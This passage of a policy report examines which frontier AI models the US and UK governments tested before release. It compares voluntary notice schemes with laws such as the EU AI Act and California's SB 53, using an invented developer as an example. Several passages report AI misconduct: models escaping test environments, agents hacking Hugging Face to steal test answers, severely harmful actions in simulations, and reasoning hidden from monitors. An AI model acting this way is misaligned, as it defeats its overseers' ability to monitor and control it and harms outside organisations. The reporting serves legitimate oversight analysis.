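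The September 2026 accord follows this advice only in part. Its December deadlines are more specific than anything in the 2023 text, but it gives Nvidia the same duties as OpenAI and does not require the companies to publish the auditors' findings.

A promise of notice could meet all three recommendations in two sentences. Alder might write: "We will notify CAISI in writing at least 30 days before anyone outside the company receives a model that beats our previous best score on our published hacking test. Within a week of the public release, we will publish the date of that notice." By then the date would reveal nothing useful to a competitor or hacker. An auditor could compare it with the release date to decide whether to award the point, with little room for two scorers to disagree.

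Alder could still publish a false date, or give Heron to a favoured customer and tell no one. CAISI could expose a false date by publishing a list of the notices it received. Detecting a secret release would take someone with access to Alder's records, such as the outside auditors that companies agreed to hire under the accord.

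## Checking which models the government saw before release

Finding out which models the government tested before release requires checking each release individually, because a signed agreement does not show that any particular model reached testers. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier developer now took part in pre-release testing. All of them had signed agreements, if Meta and Amazon don't count as major, but that did not establish which models officials would see, or when.

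### What a claim of access establishes

On 1 September, before any tester has logged in, Alder, the invented developer, could truthfully announce that it had "worked with the government" on Heron, its flaw-finding model. All it had done by then was send a letter. Real statements vary just as much in what they prove:

| Statement | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A source told Axios that OpenAI had "looped in" the White House on GPT-5.6's capabilities | A briefing | Whether officials had used the model by then |
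| Sam Altman said the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra | Officials examined something before release | Which officials, for how long, and with what access |
| Google said it gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 | Testers had a working model | Which version, and whether they finished |
| UK AISI said it tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview | Tests took place on a saved copy of the model | Whether the released model behaves the same way |
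| The American and British institutes published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Tests, methods and results | What the developer changed afterwards |

What the tests measured also matters. UK AISI used its snapshots of Mythos Preview to see whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It also published an evaluation of the model's hacking skills, but did not say in its summary whether those tests came before release. UK AISI therefore did test Mythos Preview before release, but that doesn't establish that anyone in Britain had by then measured the hacking ability that alarmed officials.

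An institute's silence about a model is weak evidence of whether it saw the model before release. A testing agreement may stop the institute from confirming that it has the model, and CAISI's public reports have reportedly been on hold since June 2026. A published evaluation doesn't prove early access either, because testers can download an open-weight model or buy an account after release.

### The record from October 2024 to November 2026

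Three of the rows below rely on two press reports about British access, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). "Unknown" means that the sources in that row don't settle the question, and a test may well have taken place.

| Developer and model | Release | US officials | UK AISI | Time before release | Source |
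| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | Tested before | Tested before | Unknown | UK AISI |
| OpenAI: o1 | 5 December 2024 | Tested before | Tested before | Unknown | UK AISI |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | No | After release | None | The Next Web; Google's statement to TIME |
| Meta: Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
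| xAI: Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | No | Unknown | Unknown | The Next Web |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent | 17 July 2025 | Early access | Safeguards tested before | About two months (UK) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Unknown | Safeguards tested before | Up to three months (UK) | OpenAI |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | No | Early access | Unknown | The Next Web; Google's launch post |
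| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Unknown | Snapshot tested before | Unknown | UK AISI |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (partners) | Briefed; testing unknown | Snapshot tested before | Unknown | UK AISI; Digital Watch |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | By early May 2026 | Unknown | Tested; timing unknown | Unknown | UK AISI |
| Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Fable's safeguards tested before | Fable's safeguards tested before | Unknown | Anthropic |
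| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 (partners), 9 July (public) | Tested before public release | Unknown | At least part of the 13-day preview | Axios |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 (partners) | Unknown | No access before release | None (UK) | Ticong |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Reviewed before | Tested before | "Limited" (UK) | OpenAI; Axios |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Unknown | Reportedly no access before release | None (UK) | Kelly |
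| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Unknown | Reportedly no access before release | None (UK) | Kelly |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Only the two OpenAI products from the summer of 2025 have a known start date for testing. For every other model, outsiders can't tell how much time officials had for testing, so they can't check how any developer has used the 30-day window in the June 2026 order.

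The British government's access is also better documented than the American government's, although American companies made all these models. That probably reflects differences in what was published more than differences in testing, since the table includes only a handful of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations.

### The 2024 dispute over British access

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico cited people close to the matter as saying that OpenAI and Meta had not given Britain's institute access to their next models. Anthropic had released Claude 3 that March without the British testing it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

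The institute gave a more positive account than Politico. In February 2024, its third progress report said that it had begun "pre-deployment testing of advanced AI systems", according to UK AISI's index of posts. Both accounts can be true, because Politico also reported that Google DeepMind had given the institute some early access, and access from one company is enough to make the institute's statement accurate.

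It is harder to say whether the others broke a promise, because the Bletchley plan had no terms specific enough to breach. By the end of the year, the complaint no longer applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had each let both institutes test a model before release.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. They objected that Google had published safety information late and had not explained what part governments had played in testing.

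Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks, some of them by UK AISI. But it told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after the model's release in March.

Google had labelled the March version "experimental" and didn't declare the model generally available until June. This gave it one more argument, that UK AISI may have received Gemini before the release that mattered. It is a poor defence, because the public could already use the model in March and a label doesn't prevent misuse.

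Google has a better case on the narrower charge. Under the Seoul text, companies should take outside evaluations into account "as appropriate" and explain how governments are involved, "if at all". Nothing in it commits them to giving any government a model before release. The parliamentarians had a stronger case about publication, because a company can't have explained the government's role at launch if it published nothing about testing until weeks later.

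### The American request to withhold models from Britain

In September 2026 the US government was the obstacle to British testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reported concern within the British government and the institute. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in Britain feared the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

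Politico reported the likely explanation on 24 September: the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

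That is hard to reconcile with the table. British testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch, and they had Astra by 3 September. The official may have meant only that Americans review a model first, in which case Britain could still receive it before release if the American review finished early. The policy may also have been newer than the official implied.

The White House's preference is a better explanation for Anthropic's decision than a safety pause, which wouldn't explain why OpenAI received the same request. A safety pause is still a possible reason, since Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions during UK AISI's July tests, and Ticong reports that Anthropic then paused some outside hacking evaluations.

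In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. UK AISI had found the original problem and was well placed to check the improvement, but it couldn't do so before launch, when Anthropic could still have changed the model.

The request also went against an April 2024 agreement between the American and British institutes to test models jointly and share access to them. On 11 October 2026, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course and that American developers could again give models to UK AISI before release without harming their relations with Washington. The reversal allows developers to share models with Britain but doesn't require them to. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times,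 *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### OpenAI's June promise

In the first week of June 2026, OpenAI said it would comply with President Trump's new order and let the government review its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The order was three days old, and officials had not yet written the procedure.

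The first test of the promise came in late June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Its executives told reporters at the time that the voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. OpenAI cooperated anyway, though Altman told staff in a memo quoted by Axios that this was "not our preferred long term model". By September the framework was ready, and Altman and Greg Brockman both said that Astra had gone through review.

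OpenAI therefore appears to have kept its word for its two most important releases of the summer. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.6, because officials and outside sources described the government's involvement. The account of Astra's American review comes mostly from OpenAI.

It is less clear whether the government saw Sol and Luna before release. OpenAI released them on 22 September, two days before Politico reported that the White House wanted to test new models before Britain did. If American testing was still under way on the 24th, OpenAI had launched the models without waiting for it to finish. They may not have needed review, though, since OpenAI rated both a level below Astra for hacking.

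### Developers with little or no record

Most of the evidence on whether the US government saw xAI's and Microsoft's models before release comes from signed agreements. Before May 2026, xAI, Microsoft and Google had not given the government any models for pre-release review, according to The Next Web. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and didn't publish one until August.

IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to give models to both CAISI and UK AISI. It is doubtful that xAI made such an agreement with UK AISI, whose index lists partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft on 5 May 2026, but none with xAI. The article may have merged an American announcement about all three companies with a British one about Microsoft.

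Of the large American developers, Meta has the least public evidence of showing its models to governments before release. The White House was still urging it to submit models in late June 2026, and no post in UK AISI's index names a Meta model in its title or summary. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) noted that the August framework leaves out open models such as Meta's. The company could therefore release one without showing it to any official and still comply with the American rules.

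Chinese developers are outside the American and British access agreements, but both governments have tested Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. UK AISI also found that two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was smaller than the six to ten months UK AISI had measured through most of 2025.

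The institute's summaries don't give a start date for testing, but testers presumably downloaded the models after release, which doesn't require the developer's permission. Testing at that point lets officials learn what attackers now have, but it gives defenders no head start. Zhipu AI, which makes GLM, signed the Seoul commitments, so signing them doesn't show that a company gives Britain or the United States early access.

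### One claim, from start to verdict

The claim that the American and British governments tested GPT-6 Astra before its release is true only if both tested it before 3 September 2026, when OpenAI first gave it to outside customers.

There is good evidence for the British half. The system card OpenAI published on 3 September includes a section on UK AISI's tests. The card's change log lists revisions up to 29 September, and none of them adds that section, so the testers must have finished this work by launch day. OpenAI wrote the account, but much of it is unflattering, which makes it more credible.

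UK AISI examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems at a difficulty the testers rated at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors have less to read when a model can do this much work without writing it out. Astra also followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. In some long hacking simulations, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that testers should have received were missing.

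According to the same section, UK AISI had limited time and couldn't complete the tests in which Astra acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. It also didn't directly test whether Astra evades monitors, so it made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. Its well-known finding that Astra attacked outsiders in simulations appeared on 28 September, more than three weeks after launch.

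The evidence for the American half is that Altman and Brockman said a review took place. Two OpenAI posts from launch week, *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026), describe testing at some length but name no government tester. *Path to Astra* refers to "external red-teaming", which is easy to misread as government testing. The system card credits four private organisations with dedicated jailbreak tests and a private company, Irregular, with hacking tests.

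UK AISI did test Astra before release, as claimed, but only in part. The US government very likely conducted a review before release, since OpenAI would be foolish to risk inventing one that the White House could deny. It probably did hands-on testing too, given OpenAI's agreement with CAISI, but the length and depth of that testing are unknown. A dated statement from CAISI saying which version it received would settle most of these questions without revealing any results.

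## Comparing voluntary schemes with laws that require notice

No law requires CAISI to publish a dated statement about Astra. Some laws do require developers to tell officials or the public about certain models. These laws can be compared by who they cover, which models trigger the duty, when the developer must act, what it must provide, what officials can do next, and the penalty for not complying.

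### The American reporting duty of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden told the commerce secretary to collect reports from every company developing or showing an intent to develop a "dual-use foundation model". He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. Biden could therefore create the duty, and his successor could end it, without Congress.

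*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines the models it covers mostly by their abilities. They are large general-purpose models that could help amateurs make weapons, find and exploit software flaws in many targets, or evade human control. A model counts even if its safeguards block those uses.

In practice, training compute triggered the reporting requirement. Until Commerce wrote better criteria, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, so officials would have known who could train a covered model before anyone trained one.

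The reports were to describe current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming for dangers such as hacking and self-replication. Officials got no power to delay a release. Under the Defense Production Act, a person who wilfully refuses to report can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a large developer, but the prison term might deter its executives from refusing.

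Commerce surveyed companies in early 2024, and in September its export control office, BIS, proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have reported every quarter on covered training that they were doing or planned to begin within six months. The rule would have specified which office to tell and when, which the 2023 White House commitments left open, and officials would often have heard about a model before its training began. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule, so there is very little evidence of how it would have worked. The 10²⁶ threshold remained in use because state legislators copied it.

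### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and CSIS notes that the European Commission can also give smaller models this designation. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt from these duties.

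Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long before a large training run, so they usually know early that they will meet the threshold. If Alder, the invented developer, began training Heron on 20 April, its notice would be due no later than 4 May, more than four months before the hospital networks received the model.

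That notice would contain little about hacking, however, because it only has to show that the model meets the threshold. A developer can add arguments that the model is exceptionally harmless for its size. Under the EU's code of practice of July 2025, developers promise a later model report that sets out the risks they looked for, the tests they ran, their safeguards, and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

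The company should give the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 working days later. European officials might therefore learn in May that Heron exists but not read the full account of its abilities until October, after American testers with voluntary access had found the eleven flaws.

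The code is an optional way to show compliance with the Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, including its two-week notice requirement, and must persuade the Commission in another way that they are managing the risks.

The Commission does not approve models before release. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €40 billion in turnover, that is €1.2 billion.

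The Act's duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The delay the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the duties on frontier models. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. An investigation that starts with a request for documents could easily take longer, so it is too early to judge the Act by its fines.

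### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework every year that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

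In California, a developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. "Deploy" includes giving the model to outside customers to use, so a launch limited to partners counts. But state officials have no right to see the report before the public does.

Developers must also send two kinds of private report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The internal-use summaries are the closest California comes to advance notice, since one might describe a model that nobody outside the company has seen. But a summary doesn't have to give a release date,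 and a model finished just after one summary could reach customers before the next is due.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Only California's attorney general can sue for it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. If Alder were large enough and put a promise to notify CAISI 30 days before release into its framework, breaking the promise would violate California law. This would make voluntary notice enforceable without a notice statute, but it would also give Alder a strong reason to remove the promise.

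California has since begun to set up outside checks on AI. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out covered audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom then issued an executive order on independent oversight and an AI "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The order revived an idea that CSIS had described three months earlier as losing support. In November his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards, so Californian developers may soon face more than a duty to publish.

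### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was much stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law largely follows California's. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds and also requires a published framework and a report with each new model.

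New York's law requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no compliance to measure yet.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, SB 315 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). According to CSIS, the law requires independent evaluation. California and New York considered that requirement but dropped it, and only ask developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. An evaluator who sees a model before launch could supply much of what a notice scheme needs, but works for the developer and need not tell any official about an upcoming release.

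### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators interpret this condition broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The requirement applies regardless of the model's size or hacking capabilities.

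The company describes its training data, filters and test results. The accompanying national standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern what a model might output or reveal, such as political subversion, discrimination, and breaches of commercial secrecy and privacy. A Chinese equivalent of Heron could probably pass by answering political questions safely, even if it could hack every hospital in the country.

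This is formally a filing requirement, but in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept its application before opening the service to the public. That makes it the only system compared here in which officials routinely hold back launches. A company that launches before its application is accepted risks a warning, an order to suspend the service, or penalties under data and cybersecurity laws.

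The measures exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. They also regulate services rather than model weights, so they probably have little effect on an open-weight model that a Chinese developer publishes for foreigners to download.

### Whether Washington overrides the states

The state laws remain in force, although President Trump has been trying to displace them. His December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Displacing the state laws would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge, because an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

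Members of Congress have proposed such an act more than once. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft has become law, and either could weaken or considerably strengthen Californians' protections, depending on what replaced SB 53.

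### The Astra allegation and other early evidence

SB 53 is the only American frontier AI law that has been in force for almost a year, and most of the public evidence about it concerns one company. In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first known accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

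In September, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made a broader allegation about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company had published in May to satisfy SB 53. In the framework, OpenAI committed to assessing every new model for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to giving the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

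OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had tested these models, and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This answers only part of the charge, because the Preparedness Framework covers hacking but, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control. Several of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment two months earlier.

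The seriousness of any breach depends on what OpenAI did privately. If it assigned the tiers but left them out of the system cards, the dispute would be over whether it published enough. If it never assigned them, it is hard to see how it followed its own framework. At one violation per release, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million for the three releases.

The allegation does not concern whether OpenAI told the government about Astra. The company may well have kept its voluntary promise of a federal review and broken a binding rule with the same model. An auditor who looked only at legal compliance would judge Astra more harshly than one who looked only at government access.

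The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over the hacking of Hugging Face in July. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models in an environment it knew to be flawed. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

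Bonta's use of older laws fits with a gap in SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) explains, citing Politico, that the break-in did not trigger the law's disclosure rules. The law's definition of a critical incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and the break-in, in which OpenAI's agents stole the answers to a test, caused no deaths. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, at least where they might get past another organisation's security and reach its confidential data.

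According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Officials learned of the undisclosed incidents, some of which may have been trivial, through an investigation with subpoenas rather than a published report or a voluntary briefing. But Bonta complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

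The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take the profits from any violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalties would total $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the total far higher. The order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

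### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who and which models | When | What officials receive | Power over release | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 White House commitments | Signatories; models above an earlier best | No date for notice | Nothing specific | None | None directly |
| US order of October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; owners of large clusters | During or before training | Training plans, security measures, test results | None | Fine or prison for wilful refusal |
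| CAISI agreements | Five developers; "major" models in the 2024 agreements | Before and after release; no public deadline | Use of the model | None | None known |
| US framework of 2026 | Volunteers; closed American models, reportedly, with advanced hacking skills | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Use of the model | None under the order | None |
| UK arrangements | Developers that cooperate with UK AISI | By private agreement | Use of the model; details of safeguards in some cases | None | None known |
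| EU AI Act and code | Models on the EU market, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks after reaching or foreseeing the line; model report around release | Notice, then a report | No approval; can order restriction or recall | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publication by release; periodic internal-risk summaries | Public reports, private summaries, incidents | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
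| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers above 10²⁶ operations | Publication by release; incidents within 72 hours | Public reports, incidents | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's filing system | Public generative AI services able to influence opinion | Before public launch | Security assessment, data and test details | Approval in practice | Warning, suspension, other penalties |

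The voluntary schemes give officials the most direct access to unreleased models. CAISI and UK AISI can use the models themselves, whereas California and New York ask for documents. The European Commission can demand access to a model, but this power is meant for investigations, not routine checks before launch. On the evidence so far, a good testing agreement would have given a government a better chance of finding Heron's weak refusal before 1 October than any of the Western statutes.

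The schemes also cover different models. Heron would fall under the European law and possibly the 2026 framework but not under SB 53. The developer of a much larger model that is not good at hacking could have to report to European and Californian authorities but have no reason to enter the federal review. European and Californian law also cover the largest open-weight models, which the August framework excludes.

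If a developer doesn't notify the government, a voluntary scheme gives officials no legal remedy and often no way to find out. Under a law that requires notice, a regulator can demand records and go to court, although small penalties weaken the threat. A $1 million fine might cost a leading developer less than delaying a release by a day. The European maximum fine is large enough to change a launch decision if the Commission shows it is willing to impose it.

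None of the American state laws lets officials veto a release. A California regulator who objected to Fable 5 could not have used SB 53 to do what the federal government did with export controls.

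## Weighing whether to make notice compulsory

Congress could require developers to tell the government about a powerful model before releasing it, but still let them decide when to release it. Debates about compulsory schemes often skip this option. Supporters of a law point to models that officials never hear about, while opponents point to the harms of licensing, which is a different policy because developers would need government approval before release.

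A law could place any of these duties on Alder, the invented developer of the flaw-finding model Heron:

| Duty | What Alder must do | If officials dislike what they learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Write to an agency by 1 September | Alder can still release Heron on 1 October |
| Notice and a waiting period | Write, then wait 30 days | Alder can release Heron when the 30 days are over |
| Evaluation | Let government testers use Heron | Alder can release Heron when the tests, or the time allowed for them, end |
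| Approval | Obtain the agency's consent | Alder can't release Heron |

Since the 1970s, companies planning a large merger in the United States have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually to wait 30 days before completing it. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents, but they have to go to court to stop the deal.

### What a president can order without Congress

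A month before the June 2026 order, Ball and Frazier (2026) asked in *Kicking the Tires* whether existing law allows President Trump to make developers submit models for vetting. They considered three statutes and concluded that none gives him clear authority.

They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because both would need stretched readings that courts would probably reject. Dismissing the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023, took more argument. Title I of that act lets a president direct companies to accept and prioritise defense contracts. Title III provides funding for critical materials and goods, for example through grants and loan guarantees. Title VII contains various supporting powers, including one to gather information from industry. Forcing a company to hand over an AI model does not fit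 neatly into any of these titles.

The argument is much weaker against notice. Ball and Frazier accept that Title VII lets officials take testimony and inspect a company's books and records, and Alder's letter of 1 September resembles a company record far more than Heron does. Ball and Frazier would answer that Congress meant this power for finding weak points in supply chains. President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting duty before any court had tested it. So under these acts a president can perhaps demand the letter, probably can't demand the model, and almost certainly can't require approval. Congress could require any of the three, subject to the First Amendment.

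Ball and Frazier think the president doesn't need to compel anyone. Developers could give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If the model looked dangerous, CAISI would tell CISA. If CISA's director then decided that a significant incident was likely and imminent, money would become available from a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which can pay for vulnerability assessments and threat hunting at public and private organisations. For Heron, the fund would pay to look for the eleven flaws at the rural hospitals that can't afford to do it themselves.

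### Arguments for a law

A voluntary scheme doesn't cover companies that choose not to join. If Alder notifies officials about Heron but a rival with an equally capable model doesn't, hospitals get no warning about the rival's model. The best counterargument is that a law would add little, because the developers whose models alarmed officials in 2026 are among the five that already have testing agreements. That is reasonable for now, but only if dangerous abilities keep appearing first at companies that have signed.

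Competition can also weaken a voluntary scheme. Suppose Alder and its rival plan to sell to the same hospitals. Neither loses customers to the other if both wait 30 days for a review, but if only Alder waits, its rival signs the hospitals first. Each company gains by skipping the review whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. A law that binds both companies removes that incentive. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, expects competitive pressure to increase as AI speeds up AI research, and argues that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

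Ball and Frazier reply that a company's reputation is at stake too. They imagine a developer releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections. If anyone then disputed the election results, the developer would struggle to explain why it had skipped federal testing. Fear of that situation probably restrains OpenAI or Google, but it would do less to restrain a little-known company or one that will run out of money unless it launches this month.

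Another argument for compulsory notice is that, without a power to demand records, officials may never learn about a model that a developer failed to report, just as California needed subpoenas to learn of many of OpenAI's testing incidents. Opponents can fairly answer that a legal duty would still have to be enforced, and that outside auditors could check notices without a statute if companies let them.

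Anthropic is willing to accept a blocking power under a fair statute, and Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies have demanded the framework's text. Both positions rest on a different argument, which is that officials already pressure developers and a law would limit how they do it. The law could specify what officials may ask for, how long they have, and where a company can appeal.

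This is a good reason to pass a statute, but only a partial reason to compel notice. Congress could restrict what officials do while keeping notice voluntary. If a law required notice but didn't amend the export control rules, Commerce could still repeat what it did in June.

### Objections and replies

Many opponents of a law think self-regulation is working. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the September accord a positive step in many ways but said it left questions open. Some of the more specific objections apply to notice better than others.

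**Free speech.** The First Amendment restricts the government's power to stop people from speaking or to make them speak. An approval rule raises the problem of stopping speech, especially for open-weight models. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not make the mathematician Daniel Bernstein get a licence before publishing encryption code, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. It is still unsettled whether model weights count as speech.

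Compulsory notice raises the other problem, compelled speech. xAI argued in a lawsuit filed in December 2025 that a California law compels speech by making developers publish summaries of their training data. In 2024 an appeals court sided with X, Elon Musk's social media company, against another California law, which made platforms report to the state how they define and police hate speech and disinformation. But that law required companies to state their positions on contested political subjects. A release date and a hacking score are facts about a product, and Alder would send them in confidence. Drug makers and banks routinely report comparable facts. The free-speech objection is therefore serious against an approval requirement but fairly weak against a short factual notice.

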